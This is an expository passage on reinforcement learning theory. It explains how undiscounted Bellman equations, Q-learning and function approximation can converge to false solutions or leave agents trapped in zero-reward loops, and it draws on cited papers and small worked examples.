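Value iteration stores and updates a value for every state, which is impractical when there are billions of them. Heuristic search avoids this when the agent's initial state is known. It starts with a rough estimate, called a heuristic, that can be computed for a state when needed. It then follows the greedy policy from the initial state, updates the visited states whose values have not yet converged, and repeats until none are left. It need not store values for states that the greedy policy never visits.

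A search can safely skip a state only if that state could not have been part of a better plan. If the heuristic is too low, a good route could look bad and the search would never examine it. Researchers call a heuristic *admissible* when it never underestimates the value sought, so an admissible heuristic is optimistic by definition. With such a heuristic, a route that looks worse than the current plan is no better than that plan.

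But false solutions also lie above V̂. *Heuristic Search for Generalized Stochastic Shortest Path MDPs* (Kolobov, Mausam and colleagues) shows how this makes the search fail. In its example, the agent can go from its initial state to either of two pairs of states, and moving within a pair gives zero reward. The agent can't leave the first pair, but it can exit the second to the goal with a reward of −1. The best terminating value of the initial state is −0.5.

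An admissible heuristic assigns 4 to the initial state, 2 to each state in the first pair and 1 to each state in the second. These values already satisfy the Bellman equation, so the search makes no updates and stops. The resulting greedy policy takes the agent into the pair with no way out.

One practical example is shutting down a nuclear reactor. The aim is to maximize the probability of success, so the reward is 1 for a successful shutdown and 0 for everything else. An agent can then insert and raise the control rods forever without penalty, which creates a zero-return loop.

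Value iteration from zero is correct for such problems, but it needs memory for every state the agent could reach. Kolobov and colleagues compared it with their own method, which searches from an admissible heuristic and removes false solutions, on 15 planning problems from a 2008 competition. With 2 GB of memory, value iteration from zero solved only the four smallest. Their method solved six, and it solved the sixth faster than value iteration solved the fourth.

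A better heuristic makes the search faster but can't by itself resolve the conflict. An admissible heuristic is at least V̂ in every state, while the theorem of Bertsekas and Yu requires a starting estimate that is at most V̂ in every state. Only V̂ meets both conditions, and V̂ is what the search is meant to find.

Optimistic exploration in reinforcement learning has the same problem. A common technique is to give every action a high initial value so that the agent favors untried actions. When it tries them, it learns what they earn and lowers the values that were too high.

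In the two rooms with an exit reward of +1, suppose that Q-learning starts with an estimate of 5 for every action and moves each estimate halfway towards its new target. The first time the agent leaves, it receives 1, and the estimate for leaving drops from 5 to 3. Walking to B earns no reward but leads to a room with an estimated value of 5, so the estimate for walking stays at 5. From the next episode on, a greedy agent walks back and forth forever. Occasional random exits don't help, because each one brings the estimate for leaving closer to 1 and doesn't change the estimate for walking.

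Theorists usually exclude such cases by assumption. *Convex duality for stochastic shortest path problems in known and unknown environments* (2022) describes the usual requirement that every step cost at least some fixed positive amount. A loop then has a negative return, so an inflated value shrinks each time the agent goes around it. Ho and colleagues still rely on the conditions of Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, which also rule out zero-cost loops. Optimistic starting estimates are safe under these assumptions, but a task that rewards only success violates them if it contains a zero-cost loop.

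### First policies and ties in policy iteration

Policy iteration starts from a policy instead of an estimate, and its result depends on that policy. The result also depends on how the method breaks ties between actions, as in the one-state problem of Bertsekas and Yu. The table lists the outcomes in the two rooms when the method always keeps the current action in a tie and when it always changes it.

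| Exit reward | First policy | A tie keeps the action | A tie changes the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | leave | leaves, return 1 | alternates forever |
| +1 | walk | leaves, return 1 | alternates forever |
| −1 | leave | leaves, return −1 | walks, return 0 |
| −1 | walk | walks, return 0 | walks, return 0 |

Neither rule finds V* in every row.

When there are finitely many states and actions and V* is finite, V̂ can be reached reliably by starting from a terminating policy and changing an action only if another is strictly better. To see why in a deterministic problem, suppose that a round of changes produced a policy that loops forever. The old policy terminated, so at least one action on the loop must be new. Under the old policy's values, each new action has a positive gain and each old one has zero gain. Adding these gains around the loop cancels the values, as in the rule for loops,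 and leaves a positive loop return. That would make V* infinite, so the new policy must terminate.

Each round of changes therefore produces a better terminating policy. There are finitely many policies, so the process stops, and the final policy's return solves the Bellman equation. This return cannot exceed V̂, and V̂ is the smallest solution, so the two are equal. The same argument works with random transitions if we replace the loop with a set of states that the new policy keeps revisiting.

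Guillot and Stauffer report that value iteration and policy iteration both converge whenever the goal is reachable from every state and no transition cycle has a positive return. The two rooms satisfy both conditions, but convergence still depends on a suitable start and, for policy iteration, a suitable rule for breaking ties.

Policy iteration also has trouble when its first policy doesn't terminate, because it has to compute that policy's value. For the policy of walking forever, the equations are V(A) = V(B) and V(B) = V(A), which hold whenever the two values are equal. The table uses the true return, 0, but a program that solves these equations directly finds no unique answer.

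Some programs instead evaluate a policy by repeated updates, starting from the previous policy's values. Suppose the exit reward is +1 and such a program has evaluated leaving, which gives (1, 1), and then switches to walking because the two actions tie. Its updates do not change (1, 1). The values are correct, but the policy never leaves, so checking only the values would not reveal the error.

Bertsekas and Yu avoid dependence on ties by adding a small penalty per step that shrinks each round. Their version starts from a policy that terminates, and every later policy also terminates.

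Ties also matter after value iteration, because a greedy policy for V̂ may walk forever. Kolobov and colleagues choose the final policy by working backwards from the goal. At each step, they pick a state that has no action yet and assign it a greedy action with some chance of leading to the goal or to a state that already has an action. In the two rooms with V̂ = (1, 1), they first assign A the action of leaving, because walking to B would lead to a room that has no action yet. B then gets its only action, walking to A.

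## How does the order of updates change the outcome?

So far, each sweep of value iteration has computed all its new values from the previous sweep's estimates. Many programs instead update one state at a time and use each new value immediately. When the Bellman equation has many solutions, the order of these updates helps determine which solution the program reaches.

If the two rooms have an exit reward of +1 and start with V(A) = 5 and V(B) = 3, updating both at once gives V(A) = max(1, 3) = 3 and V(B) = 5. The next update swaps the values back, and they keep alternating forever.

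Updating one room at a time stops the values from swapping. If A is updated first, V(A) becomes max(1, 3) = 3 and V(B) then becomes 3 as well. If B is updated first, V(B) becomes 5 and V(A) then becomes max(1, 5) = 5. Both outcomes solve the Bellman equation, but the correct value is 1.

In Q-learning, suppose that the estimate for leaving is already correct at 1, and that 5 and 3 are the estimates for walking from A and from B. With a step size of ½, each update moves one walking estimate halfway towards the other:

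| Updates so far | A first: A, B | B first: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5, 3 | 5, 3 |
| 1 | 4, 3 | 5, 4 |
| 2 | 4, 3.5 | 4.5, 4 |
| 3 | 3.75, 3.5 | 4.5, 4.25 |
| 4 | 3.75, 3.625 | 4.375, 4.25 |
| limit | 11/3, 11/3 | 13/3, 13/3 |

When A is updated first, its estimate falls by 1, then ¼, then 1/16 and so on. These steps add up to 4/3, which leaves 5 − 4/3 = 11/3. When B is updated first, its estimate rises by the same amounts, to 3 + 4/3 = 13/3. A greedy agent produces these sequences because it walks back and forth and updates the room it has just left. The room it starts in therefore determines its final values.

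If a fair coin picks the room for each update, the final value is uniformly distributed between 3 and 5. Updating A narrows the interval between the two estimates to its lower half, and updating B narrows it to its upper half. Each half is equally likely at every update.

When the steps are very small, it doesn't matter which room is updated first, but it does matter how often each room is updated. If both are updated equally often, the values settle near 4. They settle near 3.5 if A is updated three times as often as B, and near 4.5 if B is updated three times as often as A. An agent's path usually determines how often each room is updated, and this also matters in experiments where people give the reward.

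Depending on the order of updates and the step sizes, the final value can be anything from 3 to 5, but never 1. Every update moves one estimate towards the other, so both stay at 3 or above and the exit never affects them.

With an exit reward of −1, the order of updates can even determine whether the values end at V̂ or V*. From V(A) = 0 and V(B) = −1, updating A first leaves both rooms at −1, which is V̂, while updating B first leaves both at 0, which is V*.

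### Why order is harmless when the solution is unique

Suppose each walk between the rooms now gives a reward of −0.5, and the exit reward is +1 again. The only solution is V(A) = 1 and V(B) = 0.5. If the values start at V(A) = 5 and V(B) = 3 and the rooms take turns getting full updates, both orders reach this solution, but it takes six updates if A goes first and nine if B does.

Tsitsiklis (1994), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, proved a general version of this by bounding the estimates above and below. Let V* be the only solution, and let r be a number large enough that all estimates stay between V* − r and V* + r. Call the upper bound U₀, and let TU₀ be the result of updating it. Adding r to every estimate raises its updated value by at most r, so TU₀ ≤ U₀. The next upper bound, U₁, is the average of U₀ and TU₀. Repeating this step gives a decreasing sequence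 of bounds that converges to a solution, which must be V*. Lower bounds rise to V* in the same way.

Once all estimates lie below U₀, all their targets lie below TU₀. After enough updates of every state, the estimates therefore lie below U₁, then U₂, and so on. The order of updates affects how long each stage takes, but the estimates still get below each bound in turn as long as every state keeps being updated.

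In the original two rooms, without the walking cost, V* is 1 in both rooms. With r = 4, the upper bound starts at (5, 5) and stays there because (5, 5) is also a solution. The lower bound rises from (−3, −3) to (1, 1). The squeeze therefore shows only that the estimates end up between 1 and 5.

The same argument shows that exact updates in a finite problem converge to V̂ in any order if the estimates start at or below V̂, even when there are many solutions. V̂ serves as the upper bound, and the lower bounds rise to V̂ because it is the smallest solution.

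Random rewards can remove this protection. Suppose that the exit gives a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability, all estimates start at 0, and the nth update of each estimate has step size 1/n. In the first episode, the agent starts in A and leaves with a reward of 2, so the estimate for leaving becomes 2. In the next episode, the agent starts in B and walks to A, and the estimate for walking from B becomes 2. If it then explores by walking back, the estimate for walking from A also becomes 2. Further exits bring the estimate for leaving towards 1, but the two walking estimates stay at 2 because each is updated towards the other.

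### What the theory of Q-learning assumes

Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that Q-learning converges in undiscounted problems if every policy terminates and rewards are bounded. Tsitsiklis later allowed policies that never terminate and unbounded rewards with finite variance. Under his conditions, the learner may choose its next update using everything it has seen so far, and parallel processors may work with outdated values. The learner must keep updating every state–action pair, with step sizes whose sum is infinite but whose squares have a finite sum, such as 1/n.

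If every policy terminates, the updates are a contraction, which keeps the estimates bounded. When some policies do not terminate, Tsitsiklis had to assume that the estimates stay bounded. Yu and Bertsekas later proved this in *On Boundedness of Q-Learning Iterates for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, under the conditions of Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis. *Stochastic Shortest Path Games and Q-Learning* (2014) extends boundedness, and therefore convergence, to games in which one player tries to increase a total and the other tries to reduce it.

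The two rooms violate only the condition on policies that never terminate. In the runs above, the estimates stay bounded and the agent can keep updating every state–action pair. The fixed point is still not unique, and proving boundedness does not change that.

Theorems about how fast Q-learning converges usually assume even more. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (Chen and Maguluri, 2026) surveys bounds on the error after a given number of updates, and its main theorem assumes a contraction.

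### Methods that find some solution

An easy way to stop the swapping is to update both rooms at once but move each estimate only halfway to its new value. From (5, 3), this gives (4, 4), which is a solution, though still a false one.

Lee and Ryu (2023), in *Accelerating Value Iteration with Anchoring*, instead pull every new estimate back towards the starting estimate V₀, which they call the anchor. At γ = 1, their update is

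V_k = V₀/(k + 1) + k/(k + 1) · TV_{k−1}.

The anchor has weight ½ in the first update, ⅓ in the second and less in each later one. Lee and Ryu measure progress by the Bellman error, the largest difference between an estimate V and its update TV. They assume that a solution exists and that the first update lowers no value, so V₀ ≤ TV₀. The estimates then rise to a solution. For any solution V* ≥ V₀, the Bellman error after k updates is at most d/(k + 1), where d is the largest difference between V₀ and V*.

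The method converges to the smallest solution that is at least V₀ everywhere, although this isn't part of the theorem. Let W be any such solution. If an estimate is at most W, so is its update, and so is any average of that update with V₀. The estimates therefore never exceed W. Since they converge to a solution that is itself at least V₀, that solution must be the smallest one. If V₀ meets the condition and is at or below V̂, this solution is V̂. With nonnegative rewards, V₀ = 0 satisfies both requirements.

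Ordinary value iteration converges to the same solution under the same condition, because its estimates also increase and cannot exceed W. Anchoring improves only the guarantee on the Bellman error. In a corridor of ten rooms, for example, the agent can only walk towards the exit, where it receives a reward of 1, so every room is worth 1. Starting from zero, ordinary value iteration corrects one more room per update, so its Bellman error stays at 1 for nine updates and drops to 0 at the tenth. With anchoring, the error is 0.1 after nine updates. But after ten, when ordinary value iteration is exact, the anchored estimate for the farthest room is still only 1/11.

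Lee and Ryu use a similar chain to prove that their bound is the best possible at γ = 1 for methods that build each estimate from the starting estimate and earlier update steps. They give no rate for the distance to the solution, which in the corridor can be large even when the Bellman error is small.

The theorem does not cover the start (5, 3), because the first update lowers V(A) from 5 to 3. Anchoring still stops the values from swapping. The first anchored estimate is (4, 4), the next is (13/3, 11/3), and the later ones approach (4, 4).

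Lee and Ryu also combine anchoring with in-place updates, but they prove convergence only for γ < 1. If we use that version at γ = 1, the values of both rooms approach 3 when we update A first and 5 when we update B first. Lee and Ryu argue that the difficulty of finding fixed points should not prevent the study of undiscounted problems. In the two rooms, a fixed point is easy to find, but anchoring does not help to find the right one.

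### Average-reward Q-learning

Anchoring also requires a fixed point. Zurek and Chen point out that the average-reward problem lacks one unless the best gain is zero, because each update adds the gain to the values. Subtracting the best gain from every reward restores a fixed point, but the gain is unknown before learning.

Average-reward Q-learning estimates the gain as it learns. Its update is

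Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r − f(Q) + max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)],

where α is the step size, s′ is the next state and f(Q) is the current estimate of the gain. One option is to let f(Q) be the estimate for a fixed state–action pair. In a solution, f(Q) must equal the best gain, which determines the constant that one could otherwise add to every value.

Abounadi, Bertsekas and Borkar (2001) analysed this method for unichain problems, where solutions differ only by that constant. *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Wan, Yu and Sutton, 2024) extends their analysis to problems in which the agent can get from any state to any other, apart from states that it eventually leaves for good under every policy. These problems can have many solutions even after f fixes the constant.

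Wan and colleagues test the method on the earlier example with states x and y, with 1 added to every reward. Staying now earns 1, switching earns 0, and the best gain is 1. If f(Q) is the estimate for switching away from x, the value of y must be 2, but the value of x can be anything from 1 to 3.

Wan and colleagues proved that the estimates approach a connected set of solutions, which may differ from run to run, and that f(Q) converges to the best gain. From some point on, every greedy policy is optimal. In their experiment, the agent stayed with probability 0.8 and switched with probability 0.2. They ran two versions of the algorithm ten times each, for 20,000 steps per run, on this problem and on a variant with an extra starting state. Every run ended in the solution set.

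Multiple solutions are harmless here because a greedy policy for any of them maximises the average reward. Such a policy may still never collect a one-off reward. A single +1 adds nothing to a long-run average, so walking between the two rooms forever has the same average reward as leaving once. If the agent returned to B after every exit, leaving each time would earn an average of ½ per step. Walking between the rooms forever would then be worse, and the solution would be unique up to a constant.

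The guarantee also restricts the order of updates more than the shortest-path theorems do. No state–action pair's share of the updates may shrink towards zero, and updates must be spread evenly over time. All pairs must use the same schedule of step sizes, each advancing through it by its own number of updates. Wan and colleagues need these conditions because subtracting f(Q) can increase the gap between two estimates, so even the weak inequality for γ = 1 fails. An agent can meet the conditions by eventually following a fixed policy that keeps trying every action in every state, with step sizes such as 1/n.

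Yu, Wan and Sutton (2024) prove in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* that the estimates stay bounded. The 2001 analysis relied on this claim without proving it, and later work gave an incorrect argument for it.

Even if the estimates approach a set of solutions, they could keep drifting within it rather than converge to one solution. They would stay near each limit point for longer and longer, measured by the sum of the step sizes. Yu and colleagues note that this can look like convergence to a single point.

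They prove convergence to a single solution under stricter conditions, including smaller steps. Which solution is reached depends on the random history of the run, as it does in the two rooms when the order is chosen by coin flip. For an ordinary decision process where f(Q) is the estimate for one state–action pair, steps proportional to 1/n must be smaller than 1/(6n). At 1/(6n), the first million steps add up to about 2.4, compared with 14.4 for 1/n, so learning would be very slow. Wan and colleagues used 1/n in their experiment, which the single-solution theorem does not cover.

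## Does function approximation add false solutions of its own?

So far, every state or state–action pair has had its own entry in a table. Large problems have too many states for that, so programs use function approximation, which computes values from a smaller set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In a linear model, fixed numbers called features describe each state–action pair, and its value is a weighted sum of them, with the parameters as the weights. A neural network learns the features as well as the weights. In both cases, correcting the value of one state usually changes the values of others.

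This sharing can create extra solutions even with discounting, when the ordinary Bellman equation has exactly one.

### The projected Bellman equation

A limited model usually can't represent the values that a Bellman update produces, so the program replaces them with the nearest function that the model can represent. Values that the update and replacement together leave unchanged solve the projected Bellman equation. "Nearest" means having the smallest average squared error over the training data, so the equation depends on how often each state–action pair appears in the data.

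Suppose one state has two actions, each of which gives a reward of −1 and leads back to the same state. At γ = 0.9, both actions have a value of −10. A model with one parameter θ assigns the value θ to the first action and 2θ to the second. A coin flip chooses the actions in the training data, so both count equally in the fit. Both have the same updated value, t = −1 + 0.9 · max(θ, 2θ), and setting θ to 0.6t brings the model's values as close to t as possible.

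If θ is positive, the larger value is 2θ, so one round of updating and fitting turns θ into 1.08θ − 0.6. If θ is negative, the larger value is θ, and the new parameter is 0.54θ − 0.6. The projected equation therefore has two solutions, θ = 7.5 and θ ≈ −1.3. At θ = 7.5, both actions have positive values although every reward is negative. θ grows without limit if it starts above 7.5 and converges to about −1.3 if it starts below.

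With rewards of +1, the two rules become 1.08θ + 0.6 and 0.54θ + 0.6, and there is no solution. Starting from zero, θ goes to 0.6, then 1.25, then 1.95, and keeps growing.

Discounting doesn't prevent this because fitting can increase the largest difference between two estimates. Here, raising the target t by 1 raises the second action's value by 1.2, and multiplying that increase by γ = 0.9 still leaves 1.08.

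The result changes if the agent always takes the action it currently values more. The only solution is then θ = −10 with rewards of −1, and θ = 5 with rewards of +1. Each solution gives the correct value (−10 and +10, respectively) for the action the agent takes, but not for the other action.

Mehta and Meyn (2026), in *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning*, prove a general version for models with one parameter and one nonnegative feature ψ. They assume that the policy used to gather data doesn't depend on θ. Let R be the average of ψ² over the data, and let M be the average of ψ times the largest ψ available in the next state. If γM < R, there is exactly one solution. If γM > R, there are two when the average of ψ times the reward is negative, and none when it is positive. (The paper's proposition has these two signs reversed, but its own numerical example fits the version given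 here.)

In that example, the state is a number that halves at each step and then has random noise added. The two actions are chosen by coin flip and affect only the reward, and γ is 0.9. One choice of features gives two solutions if the second action earns 10 less than the first, and none if it earns 10 more.

Mehta and Meyn avoid both problems by gathering data with a policy that favours actions with high estimated values but still tries the others. Under suitable settings, at least one solution exists and the estimates stay bounded. If there is only one parameter, the estimates also converge to a solution, but there may be several, and which one they reach may vary between runs.

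### When the model can represent the true values

A second example from Mehta and Meyn has two solutions even though the model can represent the true values exactly, so a better model does not guarantee a unique solution. The example has states 0 and 1, actions 0 and 1, and γ = 0.75. The model has two features. The first is the true Q-function, so the parameters (1, 0) are correct. The second is the Q-function for a different, made-up reward.

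The two rewards are equal for action 0 in state 0 and action 1 in state 1, but differ for the other two state-action pairs. Action 1 in state 0 really earns −1.03, but its made-up reward is −4.49. An agent with parameters (0, 1) therefore takes action 0 in state 0, which earns −3.33. In state 1 it takes action 1. Its data then contain only the two pairs for which the rewards are equal, so nothing in its data would change its parameters. Calculated from the published rewards and transition probabilities, its return from state 0 is −6.56, while the best policy earns −2.92.

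A little exploration moves the second solution slightly but doesn't remove it. Mehta and Meyn ran Q-learning with this kind of exploration 500 times, for 5,000 steps each. All runs began at (0.5, 0.6), a point chosen so that about half would end near each solution.

When the agent chose all its actions at random, only the correct solution remained. But random actions caused the problem in the one-parameter example, and Mehta and Meyn know of no theory that explains why they help here. They suggest running the algorithm several times and keeping the policy that performs best.

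In *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration*, Gopalan and Thoppe (2022) had already found that runs from the same starting point can end differently. They studied a version of the deep Q-network (DQN) that replaces the neural network with a linear model able to represent the true values. Like a standard DQN, it learns from a store of past experience and computes its targets with a lagging copy of its parameters.

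Three runs on a problem with two states and two actions started from the same parameters, with a nearly optimal policy. One converged to the optimal policy, one to a worse policy, and one ended up alternating between two worse policies.

Their explanation divides the possible parameter settings into regions, one for each greedy policy. Within a region, the data come from one policy, and with little exploration the parameters move towards the values that best fit that policy. If those values lie inside the region, the parameters can settle there, even if the policy is bad. If they lie in a neighbouring region, the parameters cross the boundary and the policy changes. When the updates on both sides push towards the boundary, the policy keeps switching.

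Gopalan and Thoppe proved that the parameters, if they stay bounded, converge to a set determined by these average movements. The possible limit sets don't depend on the step sizes, the amount of stored experience or how quickly the lagging copy updates. Tuning these settings therefore can't remove a bad limit, though it may affect which limit a run reaches. By the same analysis, the true Q-function is the only possible limit when the Q-values are stored in a table and rewards are discounted.

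### Convergence to the worst policy

*Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (Young and Sutton, 2020) gives examples in which learning converges to the worst policy the model allows. The examples are undiscounted, but every policy terminates, so a tabular value function would have exactly one solution.

The agent makes its only choice in state A. Going left takes it through B and D to the end, and going right takes it through C and E. The first step earns nothing, and the next two rewards always total 0 on the left and 2 on the right. The model must give B and E the same value, and C and D the same value.

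The method is a form of policy iteration. It fits the values to the true returns in the states that the current policy visits, then chooses the direction with the higher estimated value. The order of the rewards determines what happens:

| Rewards after B (left) | Rewards after C (right) | Values of B and C after going left | Values of B and C after going right | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, +1 | −1, +3 | 0 and 1 | 3 and 2 | alternates forever |
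| +1, −1 | +3, −1 | 0 and −1 | −1 and 2 | keeps its current direction |
| +1, −1 | −1, +3 | 0 and −1 | 3 and 2 | always ends up going left |

In the last row, an agent that goes right learns that E is worth 3. The model gives B the same value, so going left looks better than going right, which is worth only 2. Once the agent goes left, it learns that B is worth 0 and D is worth −1. C shares D's value, so going right looks worse than going left, and the agent never switches back. It earns 0 instead of 2, although the fitted values are exact in every state it visits.

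These outcomes involve no loops, so the rule for loops can't explain them, and penalizing loops more heavily wouldn't help. As in the tabular case, the outcome depends on the initialization. In the second row, the agent learns the better path if its initial policy goes right with probability above ¼, and the worse path otherwise. The data matter even more than they did with a table, because the frequency of updates now determines which solutions exist, when before it could only affect which one the agent reached.

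Young and Sutton also ran Q-learning and two actor–critic methods, which learn a policy alongside a value estimate, 30 times each. On the last problem, all three methods consistently converged to the worse path. A DQN with four hidden units learned good policies on versions of all three problems. With two hidden units, 23 of 30 runs on the last problem ended with values that favoured the worse path, and the other seven kept switching. On the problem with two solutions, many of the two-unit networks first approached the worse policy, but all eventually reached the better one.

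### Underestimation in double Q-learning

Ordinary Q-learning tends to overestimate values because it uses the highest of several noisy estimates, which is often one whose error is positive. Double Q-learning reduces this by keeping two sets of estimates and using one to choose the action and the other to evaluate it. The evaluation is no longer biased upwards, but noise can still lead to the wrong choice of action, which makes the result too low.

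*On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) shows that approximation errors can create several fixed points. The paper models a network's errors as random noise added after each update, and defines a fixed point as a set of values that the update leaves unchanged on average. In its example, the noise is uniform between −1 and 1. The agent can stay in the first state for a reward of 1.1 per step, or move for a reward of 1 to a second state, where it earns 1 per step forever. At γ = 0.99, the first state is worth 110 and the second is worth 100.

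The first state has three possible values:

- At 110, the gap between staying and moving is 10, so noise of this size can't change the choice.
- At about 101.16, the agent stays with probability 92.9%.
- At about 100.16, it stays with probability 62.2%. The two actions look almost equally good, so the agent often leaves, and this in turn keeps the value of staying low.

If we apply the average update repeatedly, the middle value separates the starts that lead to the lowest value from those that lead to the highest. Starting with both states at zero leads to 100.16. Low starts were safe in the undiscounted tabular case, where V̂ was the smallest solution, but here the false fixed points lie below the correct value.

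Ren and colleagues prove that every such fixed point is the true value of some randomised policy. To rule out those with low values, they build a simplified table from the agent's experience, compute values from it, and use these as a lower bound on the targets. The bound improved results on a range of Atari games.

Ren and colleagues left open whether ordinary Q-learning could also have several fixed points under noise. It can't if the distribution of the noise doesn't depend on the current estimates. Adding the same noise to two sets of estimates leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the discounted update remains a contraction. This argument fails for double Q-learning, which chooses an action using one estimator and takes its value from the other, because a small change in the first can switch the action and cause a larger change in the value.

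### What later work has established

Until recently, it was unclear whether linear Q-learning with a policy that adapts to its estimates had a solution. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) summarises the progress since. In 2024, Meyn proved that a solution exists and that the estimates stay bounded under a suitable policy for gathering data. Work in 2025 gave a rate of convergence to a bounded region, but not to any particular solution. A stronger result needs further assumptions because there can be two solutions, as in the 2026 example.

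The amount of exploration can also change the number of solutions. *Understanding the theoretical properties of projected Bellman equation, linear Q-learning* (Lim and Lee, 2025) gives an example with one state, two actions and γ = 0.99 in which the projected equation has no solution, one or several, depending on how often the agent acts at random. In another example, raising the probability of a random action above about 0.1 adds a solution with an optimal policy, but Q-learning can't converge to it because small errors push the parameters away.

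Lim and Lee also show that with a strong enough penalty on large parameters, the solution is unique and Q-learning converges to it. But the penalty changes the equation being solved. With a table, it amounts to using a smaller discount factor. The unique solution may also give a poor policy.

Two methods for solving the same projected equation can also differ in whether they converge. In an example in *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), repeated updating and fitting multiplies the error by about −4 each time, while averaged Q-learning reaches the solution in one step. The paper also gives an example of the reverse, but Q-learning diverges there only because its step size is 0.5. It would converge with any step size below 0.2. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026) gives a condition under which the averaged Q-learning update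 is again a contraction, so the projected equation has one solution.

It is less clear how often false solutions affect large neural networks. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms* (2019) found that divergence was rare and that approximation error was not a major problem when the model was powerful. A powerful model can fit the updated values closely, so the projection barely changes them.

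A network may fit the values closely on average and still not closely enough to choose the right actions. Wissmann, Hein and colleagues (2025), in *Is Q-learning an Ill-posed Problem?*, trained a network with 64 hidden units to balance a pole on a cart, replacing its estimated targets with returns computed from the exact equations of motion. Only 28% of the training rounds produced a policy that balanced the pole reliably. Retraining on the same targets from different random initial weights gave policies of very different quality. Wissmann and colleagues attribute this to sharp jumps in the true values, which the network smooths over. Their experiment shows that accurate targets alone don't make learning reliable, but it doesn't show that there are several fixed points.

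## How does an agent become stuck in a trap?

False solutions can do harm even when each value has its own table entry, with no function approximation. In the two rooms with an exit reward of +1, an agent that values both rooms at 3 walks back and forth between them forever. Kolobov and colleagues call such a pair of states a trap.

Their definition starts from what they call the greedy graph. Begin at the agent's initial state, draw an arrow for every move that a greedy action could cause, including actions that tie for best, and do the same from every state the arrows reach. A trap is a set of states in this graph that meets three conditions:

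- Every state in the set can reach every other along the arrows, and no larger set containing it has this property.
- The set contains no goal state.
- No arrow leads out of the set.

A trap is transient if a non-greedy action leads out of it, and permanent if no action does. When both rooms have a value of 3, A and B form a transient trap, because the agent can exit but rates exiting below walking.

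For a permanent trap, add a one-way door from A to a room C. The agent can walk between C and another room, D, but can't leave the pair, and all these moves earn 0. C and D can then share any value, like the closed components of Xuan and colleagues. Each row of this table solves the Bellman equation, with the agent starting in A:

| Value of A and B | Value of C and D | Greedy actions in A | Trap |
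|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | walk to B | A and B (transient) |
| 5 | 5 | walk to B, enter C | C and D (permanent) |
| 1 | −3 | leave, walk to B | none |

The rooms have the same layout in all three rows, so whether a trap exists depends on the values as well as on the world. In *Scalable Methods and Expressive Models for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Kolobov (2013) distinguishes potential traps, which depend only on the possible moves and their rewards, from actual traps. C and D are always a potential trap, but they become an actual trap only when greedy actions lead the agent there.

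Kolobov and colleagues give states like C and D a value of −∞, since no policy reaches the goal from them. Bellman updates can't lower a finite value to −∞ here, because they set each room's value to that of the other.

### Why the false values persist

Suppose that a Q-learning agent estimates the value of leaving as 1, which is correct, and the value of walking from either room to the other as 3. In A it walks, receives 0 and arrives in B, where the best estimate is 3. The update target is 0 + 3, which equals the old estimate, so the error is zero. The error is also zero when the agent walks back. No estimate changes, whatever the step size, so the agent walks again on its next visit to A.

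The agent predicts a return of 3 but never collects any reward. Q-learning doesn't correct this prediction because it compares each estimate with one reward plus the next estimate, rather than with the rewards collected over a whole run. Here each estimate always equals the reward plus the next estimate, so the learning error is zero. A programmer who watched only that error would conclude that training had finished.

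An optimistic start, a lucky early reward or a change in the task can produce the estimates of 3. Suppose the exit reward was 3 when the agent learned all its values correctly, and it then drops to 1. The next time the agent leaves, its estimate for leaving falls below 3, and walking becomes the only greedy action. The estimates for walking stay at 3, which was correct before the change, because nothing now lowers them.

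Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, describe the same circularity in a program that computes the best probability of reaching a target. The program keeps an upper and a lower bound for every action and tries the action with the highest upper bound. Normally this brings the bounds closer together, because the lower bound rises if the action turns out well and the upper bound falls if it doesn't.

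In one example, an agent can move freely between two states, and one of them also has an exit that reaches the target with probability ½. The agent keeps upper and lower bounds on the probability that each action leads to the target. Both bounds for the exit soon equal ½, but the upper bound for moving stays at 1 in both states, because each state's bound is computed from the other's. Optimistic exploration relies on an action either proving as good as its upper bound or having that bound lowered by experience. Neither happens here, so an agent that chooses the action with the highest upper bound keeps moving between the two states.

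The error can also spread to states outside the loop. In a similar example from Palasamudram and colleagues, the bounds inside a two-state loop stay at 0 and 1, and the bounds for the initial state, which is outside the loop, stop at 0.5 and 1.

### Where traps can form

Brázdil and colleagues trace the failure to end components. An end component is a set of states, together with some of their actions, such that those actions never take the agent out of the set and let it get from any state in the set to any other. States A and B, with the two walking actions, are an example.

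Only end components can cause this failure. Suppose the bounds have stopped changing, and consider the states where the gap between the bounds is largest. In each of these states, the gap is at most the average gap over the states that the most promising action can lead to. An average can equal the maximum only if every term does, so that action leads only to states with the largest gap. If the gap is above zero, these states exclude the target and the failure state, where both bounds are exact. The program could then stay among them forever, so they contain an end component. Without end components, the gap must therefore be zero.

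In *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, Chang and Bansal (2026) use the same condition to prove that undiscounted Q-learning converges to the best success probabilities with probability 1. The condition is that there are no end components outside the states that end the task. As usual, the agent must also keep trying every action and use suitable step sizes.

They argue that the theory of stochastic shortest paths doesn't cover their problem, because there may be no policy that guarantees success. But one can treat failure as another way to end the task and give a reward of 1 only for success. Every policy then terminates, and convergence already follows from Tsitsiklis's 1994 theorem. Neither result covers the two rooms, where the agent can postpone the end forever.

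### Why exploration doesn't help

Suppose the trapped agent picks a random action 10% of the time. Half of its random actions in A are exits, so it leaves on 5% of its visits to A. Each exit confirms the estimate of 1 for exiting. The walking estimates don't change, as in the earlier run with optimistic estimates, because the target for walking from B uses the higher of the two estimates in A, which is 3.

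Exploration can also hide the problem. An episode that starts in A lasts 39 steps on average, but it always ends with a return of 1, the best possible, because delay doesn't reduce an undiscounted return. The return drops to 0 only when someone turns exploration off.

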